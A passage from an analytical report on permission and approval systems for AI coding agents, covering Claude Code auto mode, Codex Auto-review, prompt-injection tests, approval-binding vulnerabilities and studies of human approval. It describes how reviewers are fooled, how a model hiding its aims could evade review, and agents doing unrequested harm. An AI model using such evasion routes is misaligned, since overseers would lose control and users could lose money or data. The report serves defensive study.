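Edits inside the project still skip review. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), which used auto mode as a baseline for another approval system, describes the same exemption in version 2.1.288. Anthropic's current documentation, *Permission modes*, lists an exception for protected paths, where the agent's changes go to the reviewer even if an allow rule covers them.

The documentation also defines consent more precisely. The user has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch a force-push would overwrite. "You can force-push" isn't enough, and an approval normally covers one action. The 17% figure comes from the March version, so it doesn't measure how reliably the reviewer now applies this test.

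A user can also forbid something in conversation, for example by typing "don't push". The reviewer enforces that instruction only while the message remains in its input. In a long session, Claude Code may lose the message when it shortens the conversation to save space. Anthropic therefore recommends a fixed deny rule for anything that must never happen.

The reviewer now runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default and receives somewhat more information. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks whether any exists and includes the result in the reviewer's input. The input also includes `CLAUDE.md`, a file of standing instructions that often belongs to the project. This file provides context about what the user considers normal, but if the project came from a stranger, the stranger may have written it.

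Claude Code now refuses a call if the review takes place on Anthropic's servers and returns no decision. But a run without a user present no longer ends when it reaches the limit on blocks. The blocked action doesn't run, and the agent keeps working. This keeps long jobs from failing because of a few mistaken blocks, but it also gives a misled agent more attempts.

The reviewer relies on the user's messages for authorization, so it can decide differently on the same call depending on where the request appeared. *Ajar* (2026), a study of how much access agent defences leave open, placed instructions for particular calls in the system prompt and recorded auto mode's decisions. When the same instructions appeared in the user's message, auto mode allowed every call. This is mostly what users would want, but the reviewer protects them less if they paste in a stranger's instructions without realizing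 what the instructions would do.

### Codex Auto-review

OpenAI released a similar feature, Auto-review, in April 2026, but it reviews only actions that need to go outside a sandbox. The sandbox normally lets Codex edit files only in certain folders and blocks network access. When an action would exceed those limits, Codex requests permission, and the reviewer answers in place of the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* says that turning the feature on doesn't widen the sandbox.

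Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use:

- 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox.
- 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused 7.
- After 4 of the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue. After the other 3, it stopped and asked the user.

With manual approval, the user would have faced 720 questions instead of 3. This reduction depends on the sandbox as much as on the reviewer, because more actions need review when the sandbox is tighter. OpenAI advises users who get too many reviews to adjust the sandbox for their routine work instead of getting the reviewer to approve more.

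Unlike the reviewer in Claude Code, this reviewer receives tool results and the agent's visible messages, though not its hidden reasoning, and it can look up missing facts with read-only checks. In the mail example, it could read the stranger's email and compare the account number with the one on file, which Anthropic's reviewer can't do. But the email could also mislead it. Neither company has published a comparison of the two approaches using the same model, so it isn't clear which makes fewer mistakes overall. Anthropic found that extra context made its reviewer worse, but this may not hold for another model with different instructions.

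Trębacz and colleagues report how often the reviewer, which then ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking, refused dangerous actions in synthetic tests:

| Test | Dangerous cases refused |
|---|---:|
| Overeager actions | 90.3% |
| Prompt injection leading to code execution, stolen secrets or uploads | 99.3% |
| Hard cases from MonitoringBench | 96.1% |

In the MonitoringBench figure, a case counts as caught if the reviewer would refuse any action in the sequence, so an earlier harmful step might still have run. The prompt injection figure falls to 90.2% when it includes deletion and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues say that most of the additional misses were cases that weren't serious, and that researchers often agreed with the reviewer.

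OpenAI's reviewer agreed with users on 99.1% of the real requests they had approved. Users sometimes approve things they shouldn't, so a few of the refusals may have been right, and 0.9% isn't exactly the false-positive rate. The reviewer missed 9.7% of overeager actions, but that figure isn't comparable to Anthropic's 17% because OpenAI wrote its cases, while Anthropic collected them from real sessions.

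Auto-review also stops the agent's current turn after 3 consecutive refusals or 10 refusals in the last 50 reviews. A user can overrule a refusal, but only for one retry of that exact action. The reviewer then assesses the action again, taking the user's decision into account, and can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of block.

OpenAI reports that its own testers misled the reviewer into approving commands, and Trębacz and colleagues don't expect such a system ever to offer firm guarantees. They also warn that a model deliberately hiding its aims could word a request so that it looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where nothing triggers a review. A harmful edit to a file that Codex may already write to therefore never reaches the reviewer, a gap much like the one AmPermBench found in Claude Code.

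### The tests of August 2026

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans, and it has since extended that default to all plans. It justified the change with several tests, including a comparison with 1,053 paid testers and two projects with outside organizations.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared the attacks that worked, Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, and Apollo tested it again with attacks that Anthropic hadn't seen. Anthropic describes the work as a joint pilot and doesn't say who paid for it.

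The share of attacks that the reviewer missed fell from 12% to 7%. These figures combine new attacks with the ones Anthropic had used to improve the reviewer, so they may slightly overstate the improvement. On the new attacks alone, the reviewer caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If it had originally missed 12% of the new attacks too, it would now miss about 8%. The improvement seems to extend beyond the examples that Apollo shared. Anthropic warns that the 7% isn't an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

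Anthropic commissioned the other test from Trajectory Labs, which compared Claude Code 2.1.205 with Codex 0.144.5, the latest public versions on 17 July. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 prompt injection scenarios, did not share them with Anthropic, and ran each one 10 times. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Agent and model | Without a reviewer | With a reviewer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Code (Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) | 0.09% | 0 of 720 |
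| Codex (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 19.03% | 5.83% |

Most of the difference between zero and 5.83% was there before either reviewer took part. Even without auto mode, Claude Code's models resisted nearly every attack, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. Auto-review cut successful attacks on Codex by about 70%. The test is therefore better evidence that Auto-review helps than that auto mode does. It also shows that the Claude models were safer against these attacks with or without a reviewer.

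A result of zero in 720 attempts is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4%, even if the attempts were independent. They were not independent, because each of the 72 scenarios ran ten times. Those scenarios can cover only a small part of what attackers might try. Trajectory Labs used its own browser tools for both agents, so the test left out the protections built into each company's browser extension.

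OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these results, and Anthropic acknowledges that the new version could perform differently. *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* (2026), a practitioner's article, describes a 5 August release that turns on Auto-review by default for OpenAI's specialized cybersecurity model. The article gives no new error rates, and the release it describes may not be the one Anthropic meant. The 5.83% figure therefore applies to version 0.144.5 and may not hold for later versions.

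In 2026, researchers at the AI Now Institute still got both products to approve harmful commands (Infosecurity Magazine, *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*). Anthropic continues to recommend that a person review the agent's actions for high-stakes changes to systems that customers depend on.

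## What a human approval covers and how it can miss the action

When a person replaces the automatic reviewer, they usually answer with a single click. The click doesn't include a recipient or an amount, so the framework has to use its own records to determine which call the click applies to. If those records are wrong, or the prompt described the call badly, the click can authorize something the person never agreed to.

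### The life of an approval

Suppose the mail assistant proposes paying £450 to Harlow's account on file, which ends in 9020, and the gate returns *ask*. The approval then goes through six steps.

| Step | What the framework does | What must stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | Stops `send_money` before it runs | The tool, recipient and amount that the agent proposed |
| Record | Stores the call under an identifier | The stored call matches the held call, including who requested it |
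| Show | Displays a description to the owner | The description matches the stored call in everything that affects the decision |
| Answer | Receives a yes or no | The answer concerns this request and comes from someone who may approve it |
| Match | Finds the held call that the answer belongs to | The agent, tool and arguments match the record |
| Run | Makes the payment | The account and amount are still the ones the owner saw |

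*Loopjacking* (Kumar, 2026) sets a single requirement for the whole sequence. An approval may authorize an operation only if the operation about to run is materially the same as the one the person reviewed, and the approval is still valid for the current principal, task and scope. "Materially" allows differences that have no effect, such as writing £450 as £450.00.

### Forged confirmations in Google's ADK

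Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) lets developers require confirmation before a tool runs. According to its documentation, ADK pauses the tool and sends the application a request, which can include an explanation for the person answering. The application can pass the request on through a web page, email or chat, and then returns the answer with the request's identifier.

The identifier indicates which request an answer is supposed to belong to, but the Python version of ADK didn't check enough of the rest. NVD's *CVE-2026-18236 Detail* (2026) lists three things that the framework failed to verify:

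- that the tool belonged to the agent that was about to run it;
- that the tool required confirmation at all;
- that the arguments in the confirmation matched the original call in the session history.

Anyone who could insert events into that history could therefore forge a confirmation and make ADK run a tool without authorization. In the mail example, ADK might be holding a £450 payment to Harlow when a forged confirmation arrives for £4,500 to another account. Without the last check, ADK could accept the confirmation and pay the larger sum.

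Google rated the fault 9.3 out of 10, assuming the attacker needs no privileges. trackr.live's *CoreBreak* points out that the real difficulty of an attack depends on how developers built the application. An application that accepts session history from its users is much more exposed than one that only lets its own code write the history.

Version 2.5.0 fixed the fault. OSV's *CVE-2026-18236* (2026) lists all earlier versions as affected, but confirmations first appeared in version 1.14.0, so versions before that presumably didn't have the fault. Upgrading doesn't make old approval records more reliable. As trackr.live notes, a record from before the fix can't prove by itself that the tool and arguments that ran were the ones someone approved. To check last spring's payments, a company would have to compare its approvals with the bank's records.

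### A tool request that no model made

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a cloud service for running agents, had a related fault earlier in the process, at the step where the model proposes a tool call. AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026) explains that the service could run a tool without consulting the model if the last message in a user's request contained a call to that tool.

The user had to be authenticated and could call only the tools the agent already had. The damage therefore depended on how much the agent's owner relied on the model to refuse bad requests. Suppose the bookkeeper may chat with a mail assistant that is instructed to pay only invoices in the ledger. The bookkeeper could have submitted a finished `send_money` call to make a payment the model would have refused. AWS says the fault also bypassed security controls associated with the model. A separate gate that checked every tool call,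 wherever it came from, could still have stopped the payment.

ADK and AgentCore both accepted an entry in the conversation without checking that it came from the right source. An attacker could forge the person's answer in ADK, and a user could forge the model's request in AgentCore.

AWS now rejects these messages on its servers, so customers of the service don't have to change anything. Developers who use Strands, AWS's open-source kit for building agents, still have to protect themselves. trackr.live reports that the Python version of Strands runs a tool call directly if the message history ends with one, which lets it resume a paused run. According to the Strands documentation, the agent treats this history as trusted. The design is safe only if callers can't add tool calls to the history.

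### GhostApproval and the wrong file name

Even a genuine answer to the right request can authorize the wrong action if the approval prompt was misleading. In July 2026, the security company Wiz reported a fault of this kind in six coding assistants.

Wiz's *GhostApproval* describes a test with symbolic links, which are folder entries that point to files elsewhere. In a malicious project, a link with the name of an ordinary settings file pointed to a sensitive file outside the project, such as the one that determines who can log in to the developer's computer. When the assistant edited the supposed settings file, it changed the sensitive one.

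| Assistant | What the user saw | Response by 8 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | A prompt that named the link | Anthropic rejected the report, though newer versions warn about links |
| Cursor | A proposed change that named the link | Fixed in version 3.0 |
| Google Antigravity | A prompt that named the link | Fixed |
| Amazon Q Developer | An Undo option after the edit | Fixed in language server version 1.69.0 |
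| Windsurf | Accept and Reject buttons after the edit | Acknowledged the report, but no fix yet |
| Augment | No prompt | Acknowledged the report, but no fix yet |

Claude Code's model recognized in its reasoning that the file was a link to a different settings file, but the approval prompt named only `project_settings.json` as the file to edit. The framework seems to have written the prompt from the path in the tool call. It could have followed the link and displayed the real destination, which would be safer than relying on the model to mention it.

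Windsurf and Amazon Q Developer changed the file before the user could answer the prompt, so the user could only undo the edit. Undoing it restores the old file but may not reverse the edit's effects. If the file controls logins, someone may have logged in before the user clicks Reject. A similar prompt in the mail assistant would appear after the bank had sent the money, and a user who refused would have to ask the recipient to return it.

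The Hacker News reports no sign that GhostApproval has been used in real attacks. It also reports that Adversa AI had found the same pattern in May in six agents, including GitHub Copilot, Grok Build, Claude Code and Cursor. Given these independent discoveries, the pattern is unlikely to be an isolated programming mistake. The agents asked the user to approve the path in the call, then let the operating system follow that path to another file.

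An approval prompt can also leave out part of a command. Kumar tested an OpenClaw version from February 2026 that displayed only a fragment of a shell command and then ran all of it, including the hidden part that had the real effect. The next release compared the full command with the displayed text and blocked it if the two differed.

### Whether the user had consented

AWS, Google and Cursor treated GhostApproval as a vulnerability. Anthropic told Wiz that the attack fell outside its threat model, because the user had confirmed that they trusted the folder and then approved the edit. Wiz replied that informed consent requires accurate information. A user who sees the name of a harmless settings file can't make a meaningful decision about a file that controls logins.

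Anthropic's point about the folder has some merit. A malicious project that the user trusts can already start helper programs with the user's full rights, so the link may give an attacker little more. But this doesn't explain why approving an edit to one file should cover another. The user answered a prompt about a particular file, and Claude Code would have had no reason to show that prompt if trusting the folder had already settled which files the agent could edit.

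Wiz therefore has the better argument about the approval, even if Anthropic is right that trusting a malicious project is dangerous with or without the link. An accurate prompt would also help with honest projects, where a contributor might add a link that the other developers don't notice.

The companies also disagree about when Claude Code began to warn users. Wiz says versions from 2.1.173 follow links and warn before writing to sensitive files, and ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* dates the warning to around the time of Wiz's announcement. Anthropic says it added the warning in version 2.1.32 on 5 February, nine days before Wiz sent its report, as part of its own security work. However, Wiz lists the later version 2.1.42 as affected, so the early warning may not have covered the case Wiz tested.

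### Changes between the approval and the action

Even if the prompt shows the real destination, someone could change the link while the user is reading. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use gap, in which a program checks something and acts on it later, when it may have changed. In most software the gap is very short, so an attacker needs good timing, but waiting for approval can leave it open for hours.

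Payments have the same problem when they identify the payee by name, because a name, much like a symbolic link, can point to a different account after the approval. Suppose the owner approves "Pay Harlow £450", and the framework looks up Harlow's account number afterwards. If someone changes that number in the supplier file in the meantime, the money goes to a different account, even though the tool, name and amount all match what the owner approved.

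The arguments can also change after approval. Kumar tested several released agent products with mock transfers. In two of them, one user could request a transfer but only someone else could approve it. The approver saw and accepted a transfer of 20 units to a vendor. The requester then changed the pending call, and the product ran a transfer of 2,000 units to another destination without comparing the new arguments with the approved ones. The attack required no precise timing because the approval remained usable after the change.

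One of these products was vulnerable only with a custom permission policy that let the requester edit a pending run. It ran the original transfer under a policy that forbade such edits. Kumar also tested OpenAI's Agents SDK as a comparison. It kept each approval tied to its exact call, even after saving and resuming the run, and rejected the altered call, so pausing for approval doesn't have to create this fault. Kumar chose the products to illustrate different designs, so the results don't show how common the fault is.

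Standards can also leave open what an approval covers. Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for communication between agents, lets a task receive new messages while it waits for authorization. This lets someone correct a mistake, but the task can also change before the answer arrives. According to Kumar, the project has since added a section explaining that the waiting state is only a signal and doesn't grant permission. Whoever builds the system has to define what the person authorized and make sure it is checked again before the system acts.

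### An approval record for `send_money`

A framework can close these gaps by storing everything the approval depends on and checking it again just before the call runs. Let r be the approval record and c the call that is about to run at time t. The framework runs c only if all of the following hold:

- requester(c) = requester(r);
- the approver's scope covers c;
- tool(c) = tool(r);
- arguments(c) = arguments(r);
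- target(c) = target(r);
- t < expiry(r);
- nobody has used r before.

Suppose the owner approves the £450 payment to Harlow at 10:02. Before the framework makes the payment, the amount in the pending call changes to £4,500.

| Field | In the approval record | In the call at 10:05 | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requester | Mail assistant, current session | Mail assistant, current session | Yes |
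| Approver's scope | Owner, payments up to £5,000 | Payment of £4,500 | Yes |
| Tool | `send_money` | `send_money` | Yes |
| Final arguments | Harlow, £450 | Harlow, £4,500 | **No** |
| Resolved target | Account ending 9020 | Account ending 9020 | Yes |
| Expiry | 10:12 | 10:05 | Yes |
| Single use | Not used | First use | Yes |

The framework refuses the payment. The new amount might be legitimate, for example if the assistant has found another invoice, but the owner has to approve it separately. A framework that compared only the tool and the recipient would have paid £4,500.

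The other fields prevent different faults. Checking the approver's scope would have stopped the bookkeeper in CVE-2026-28473, whose token didn't include the right to approve commands. Recording the resolved target prevents a payment to a new account under an old name. For file edits, the resolved target would be the real file instead of the link. An approval also needs an expiry because it can become outdated even if nothing in the call changes. If the owner approves a payment to Harlow in the morning and then pays by hand that afternoon, the approval shouldn't lead to another payment.

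The arguments have to be the final ones because an approver may change them. In an example from the ADK documentation, an employee requests time off and the manager's answer contains the number of days approved. The tool grants the smaller of the two numbers:

days granted = min(days approved, days requested).

The manager can therefore narrow the request but can't accidentally broaden it. If the owner of the mail assistant reduced a payment from £450 to £400, the record would have to give the amount as £400.

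The framework should mark a single-use approval as used before contacting the bank. Otherwise, two copies of the same answer could both pass the check. If the connection then fails, the framework should find out whether the bank made the payment before trying again, because reusing the approval could pay Harlow twice.

The framework also has to keep the record where the agent can't edit it. It can then run the stored call instead of rereading the arguments from the conversation, so later changes to the conversation don't affect it. It still has to check the target, the expiry and whether the approval has already been used.

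*Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026) presents a prototype of such a record for Claude Code. A separate process uses a secret key to create a token for each approval, and the agent doesn't receive the key during approval. The token covers the principal, agent, session, tool, arguments, scope and expiry. However, the prototype kept the key on the computer's disk, so an agent with enough access to the machine might have been able to get it.

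Wang applied the token's rules to 118 recorded runs. The rules blocked every case in which a sub-agent used an approval that the user had given to the main agent. They also blocked every use of an approval from another session, although Wang had created those mismatches artificially. But they did almost nothing to stop approved commands that had more effects than their text suggested.

### When the prompt is accurate but incomplete

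In one of Wang's scenarios, the user approved a Git command that saves selected changes to a project's history. The project contained a hook (a script that Git runs automatically) that added all other changes to the selection. In 9 of 20 runs, Claude Code saved an edit that wasn't named in the approved command. The token would have stopped only one of these runs, in which the agent had added another command to the approved one. It would have allowed the other eight because every field matched.

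Wang planted the hook, so 9 in 20 isn't an estimate of how often this happens in ordinary projects. Wang also decided what each approval should cover instead of asking users what they had understood. Still, the example shows the limit of comparing calls. The user had approved the exact command that ran but couldn't tell from its text what it would do in that project.

In *Agent Approval Laundering*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured this gap with 111 pairs of approval records and executions. They sorted effects into six broad classes, such as changing files or using the network, and checked whether each record covered the effects that occurred.

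| Information used | Records that missed at least one effect |
|---|---:|
| Only what the record explicitly stated | 40 of 111 |
| Also what such commands normally do | 17 of 111 |
| Also the project's configuration | 13 of 111 |

In one case, an agent asked for permission to install the packages a web development project needed. The record named the command correctly, but the installation also started a script that wrote a file. Anyone familiar with package installation would have known that files might change. In another case, an agent used a documentation tool that contacted a remote server, and only the project's configuration showed this.

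Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on rules that use only the approval record. If two installation commands look identical in that record, but one project's script is harmless and the other's should be refused, such a rule has to treat both the same way and so can't be right both times. The same applies to a person who sees only the prompt.

The proposed repair predicts a command's effects from the project's files and adds them to the record before anyone decides whether to approve it. In a test on 17 further workflows, this reduced the number of missing effects from 10 to 3. The predictions might help a user notice that an installation will contact the network, but they are too broad to settle many decisions. For example, "changes files" could mean adding a log entry or adding a login key.

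An approval prompt can omit a relevant fact from an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A hostile vendor note leads the agent to copy individual invoice rows into `report.csv`, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The prompt can show the correct tool, file and recipient without revealing that the file contains the rows the user wanted to keep private.

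Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of prompts on 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind:

| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved |
|---|---:|---:|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% |
| Original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% |
| The same information, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% |

Showing people the exact arguments seems to help, but they still approved 43.3% of the unsafe requests. A framework with perfect approval binding would have carried out those requests as approved. The study was small and exploratory, and the difference between the last two prompts could be due to chance. It also assumed that the framework had found the right consequence to display, which is difficult for a framework that can't track where a file's contents came from.

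### What "always allow" approves

Many prompts offer to allow similar calls in future. If the user accepts, the framework stores an allow rule. The approval record above can't give the same protection to later calls that match the rule, because nobody has reviewed their final arguments.

Suppose the owner approves the £450 payment to Harlow and clicks "always allow". Depending on the framework, the new rule might cover:

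- payments of exactly £450 to the account ending 9020;
- payments of any amount to that account;
- every use of `send_money`.

The owner saw the same payment and clicked the same button in each case. Under the last rule, the assistant could pay the stranger's next invoice without asking the owner.

Wang found that Claude Code's permanent allow rules don't record the session in which the user created them, so a rule from one task can apply to an unrelated task weeks later. Wang counts this as a failure of the approval. That seems too strong in general, because a user who clicks "always allow" probably expects the choice to last beyond the session. Still, without a record of the session, it is harder for the framework to remind the user why a rule exists or to remove it when the task is finished.

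A better prompt would show the rule instead of only the current call. It could ask, "Allow payments to the account ending 9020, up to £500 each and £1,000 a month, until 31 December?" The owner could then judge the permission the framework is about to store. They still wouldn't have seen the individual payments, so the assistant could pay a mistaken invoice from Harlow if the amount stayed within the limits.

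## How well people catch dangerous requests

An approval record can guarantee that the payment that runs is the one the owner approved, but it doesn't help if the owner approves the stranger's invoice. It is hard to measure how often people make that mistake in ordinary use, because nobody knows which prompts they should have refused. Researchers have to plant dangerous requests and count how many people refuse.

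### The test with 1,053 testers

Anthropic published the largest such experiment in August 2026, along with its other tests of auto mode. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about permission prompts. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving the prompt did no damage.

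The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). Auto mode's reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). The reviewer blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers refused 6 that the reviewer allowed. The other figures follow by subtraction:

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
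| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a command had to get past both the reviewer and the person, they would stop 943 commands (137 + 800 + 6), or 89.6%. That is only 0.6 percentage points more than the reviewer stops alone.

The testers also tended to miss the same commands as the reviewer. They refused 14.6% of the commands that the reviewer blocked, but only 5.2% of the 116 that it allowed. If the two made their mistakes independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of those 116 commands instead of 6. Some commands probably looked harmless to both. Multiplying the two miss rates would therefore overstate the safety of adding a person as a second check.

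Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed the same. The decline is consistent with people getting tired of prompts, but part of it could be because testers who approve everything without reading may be more likely to reach the fiftieth prompt.

Each tester faced only one dangerous command, so the results don't show whether one tester in seven reads every prompt or every tester reads about one prompt in seven. In the first case, a company could have the careful people handle approvals, but in the second, even its best reviewer would miss most dangerous commands.

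### Whether the result carries over to real work

With 1,053 testers, the 95% confidence interval for the refusal rate is about 11.5% to 15.7%, so chance has little effect on the result. The larger doubts are about who ran the study and what the testers had at stake.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and used the result to justify a change to the product. The counts could still be right, and an outside vendor recorded the testers' answers. But Anthropic decided what to publish, and its announcement doesn't include the commands or how many different ones there were. Willison (2026) accepts that asking people to approve every few steps won't produce safe behaviour, but notes that the reviewer still missed 11% of the commands. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection, which this experiment didn't test.

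The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own code. Someone who approves a destructive command there loses nothing, and may reasonably assume that the researchers have made it safe. A survey in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that the setting affects what people approve. Of the 107 software practitioners who answered its questions about permissions, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant a permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and 30.8% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. The 13.6% may therefore understate how often developers would refuse the same command on a system they care about.

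The choice of commands in Anthropic's study probably helped the reviewer. The commands were clearly dangerous, and Anthropic inserted them into the prompt, so they didn't have to follow from the tester's task. An agent's real mistakes are often closer to what the user asked for. Ji and colleagues found that auto mode let through 81% of dangerous actions when the user's request left its limits unclear. People might also do worse in these cases, but nobody has given the same ambiguous requests to both people and the reviewer.

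Anthropic also didn't report what share of harmless prompts the testers refused. Without this false-alarm rate, their refusal rate is weak evidence of judgement, because someone who refused every prompt would catch every dangerous command. The missing figure probably wouldn't reverse the result, though. In Anthropic's March test on ordinary calls, the reviewer blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. Even if the testers had refused no harmless prompts, they would have been only 0.4 percentage points better than the reviewer on harmless calls and 75 points worse on dangerous ones. These figures come from two different tests, but the gap is large enough that the conclusion doesn't depend on precise numbers.

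### Two experiments that measured false alarms

Two smaller studies recorded how often people refused both good and bad requests, and in both, people caught far more of the bad ones. One is Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, in which people who didn't work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. One group of 34 approved or refused each of the assistant's 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The other is Hossain and colleagues' comparison of approval prompts. The table uses the group from that study that saw only a short description, which is closest to an ordinary prompt.

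| Study | Bad requests shown to each person | Bad requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Anthropic | 1 per session | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Yan | 7 of 18 | 59.6% | 5.9% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 6 of 12 | 45.0% | 8.3% |

One likely reason for the difference is how common the dangerous requests were. When half the requests are dangerous, people soon learn that they are expected to refuse some. In Anthropic's study, a tester could answer dozens of requests without seeing a dangerous one, which is much closer to ordinary use. Hossain and colleagues also asked their participants to act as reviewers, whereas Anthropic's testers were trying to get coding work done.

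The requests differed as well. Yan described each action in plain language, including the money or data involved, while a developer often has to work out what a shell command does. Some of Yan's "overreach" was also fairly welcome. In the group that approved every action, 30 of 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 7 let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Excluding the airport call, the group refused 67.6% of the overreach.

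People can do much better than 13.6% when they expect bad requests and understand what they are reading, but both conditions are rare in a long coding session.

### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic says Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% it reported in March. It takes this as a sign that many users approve prompts without reading them.

The approval rate alone can't show how well people catch dangerous requests. Suppose the mail assistant asks its owner about 100 payments, 2 of which are fraudulent. An owner who checks every account number and refuses those 2 approves 98%, but so does an owner who refuses 2 payments at random and probably lets both frauds through. Similarly, OpenAI's automatic reviewer approved 99% of the requests in the company's own sample, but that rate doesn't show that it failed to check them.

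To put this more generally, let d be the share of prompts that are dangerous, c the share of dangerous prompts that people refuse, and f the share of harmless prompts that they refuse. The overall refusal rate is

dc + (1 − d)f.

Many combinations of c and f could produce a 3% refusal rate. If one prompt in a thousand is dangerous, refusing every dangerous call accounts for only 0.1 percentage points of that rate, so nearly all refusals must be of harmless calls. Users may refuse those because they dislike the agent's approach or want to do the step themselves. The planted commands are better evidence of inattention because the researchers knew the right answer.

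Anthropic contrasts the 3% with the 39% of plans that users reject. A plan describes how the agent intends to do a whole task, and Claude Code can show it to the user for approval before starting. The higher rate shows that users don't automatically accept everything, but a user can reject a plan because it uses the wrong method or leaves something out, without thinking it dangerous. Plans also give people more to disagree with than a single command does, so the two rates measure attention to different kinds of questions.

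Users may also supervise the agent without refusing prompts. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an earlier Anthropic study of millions of interactions, in which experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% of practitioners said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent while it works. Interrupting can catch an agent that is going in the wrong direction, but it comes too late for a command that deletes files immediately.

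### How many users have turned prompts off

Many users never see the prompts they might have refused. Anthropic gives these figures for Claude Code, the first of them for June 2026:

- 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands, and this share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.
- 5% had a rule that allowed any shell command, and another 43% had one that allowed a whole interpreter such as Python.
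- 62% had either used `bypassPermissions`, which turns off the usual prompts, or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.
- 25% of interactive sessions started with `bypassPermissions` on.

Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% in the second item are shares of all active users or only of those with allow rules. If they are shares of all active users, almost half of active users had a very broad rule; otherwise, about a quarter did. The 62% also combines people who turned off all prompts with people who may have only stopped repeated questions about one harmless command.

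Without an automatic reviewer, there usually isn't a person reading each command. In a quarter of interactive sessions, nobody is asked to approve commands at the start. Anthropic said in March that auto mode was an improvement for people who skip permission checks, but arguably a step backwards for those who carefully approve every action. The August study doesn't contradict this, because it measured average testers, not careful ones.

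### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared the two approaches in real use, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. It included only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on how much harm the agent had done and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode had the lower share at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

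These sessions involved real projects, so they avoid the main weakness of the tester study. However, users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. Anthropic advised people to review high-stakes changes to production systems by hand. If users followed that advice, the manual group would have included more of the sessions that could damage a production database, regardless of how well people reviewed requests.

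Both percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, and serious unrequested harm occurs in 6 of them. If the safety system flags 95 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares are 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes are equally safe. Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions it flagged in each mode, so we can't rule this out.

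Allow rules make the comparison even harder, because a user in manual mode with a broad rule for Python would see no prompt before a harmful Python script ran. Some of the harm in the manual group may therefore be due to missing prompts rather than bad decisions.

Public reports of damage show the same problem from the other side. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing access to files. They classified 158 as confirmed harm and the others as demonstrated attacks or weaknesses. User review played a part in 105 of the 290:

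- In 80, the user had let actions run without asking.
- In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the action.

The two groups add up to more than 105 because some reports belong to both. In one uninformative prompt, the agent asked to run a Python setup script without saying what the script would do.

The 80 reports don't show that prompts would have prevented the damage. If those users had behaved like Anthropic's testers, they would have approved most of the harmful actions. The reports also can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because people post about the damage agents cause but seldom about prompts that prevented it. They do show that the dangerous cases in experiments also happen in real use. Among the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the user recovered the data, 40% involved a permanent loss.

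### Approval fatigue and other explanations

The usual explanation for these results is approval fatigue, in which people see so many prompts that they stop paying attention. The idea comes from research on older kinds of software. Hossain and colleagues cite 2010 work by Böhme and Köpsell, which found that people accept consent dialogs with little thought if they look like familiar boilerplate. In 2012, Felt and colleagues found that few people paid attention to or understood the permission screens they saw when installing an app. Salerno and colleagues cite evidence that people pay less attention to security warnings after seeing them repeatedly.

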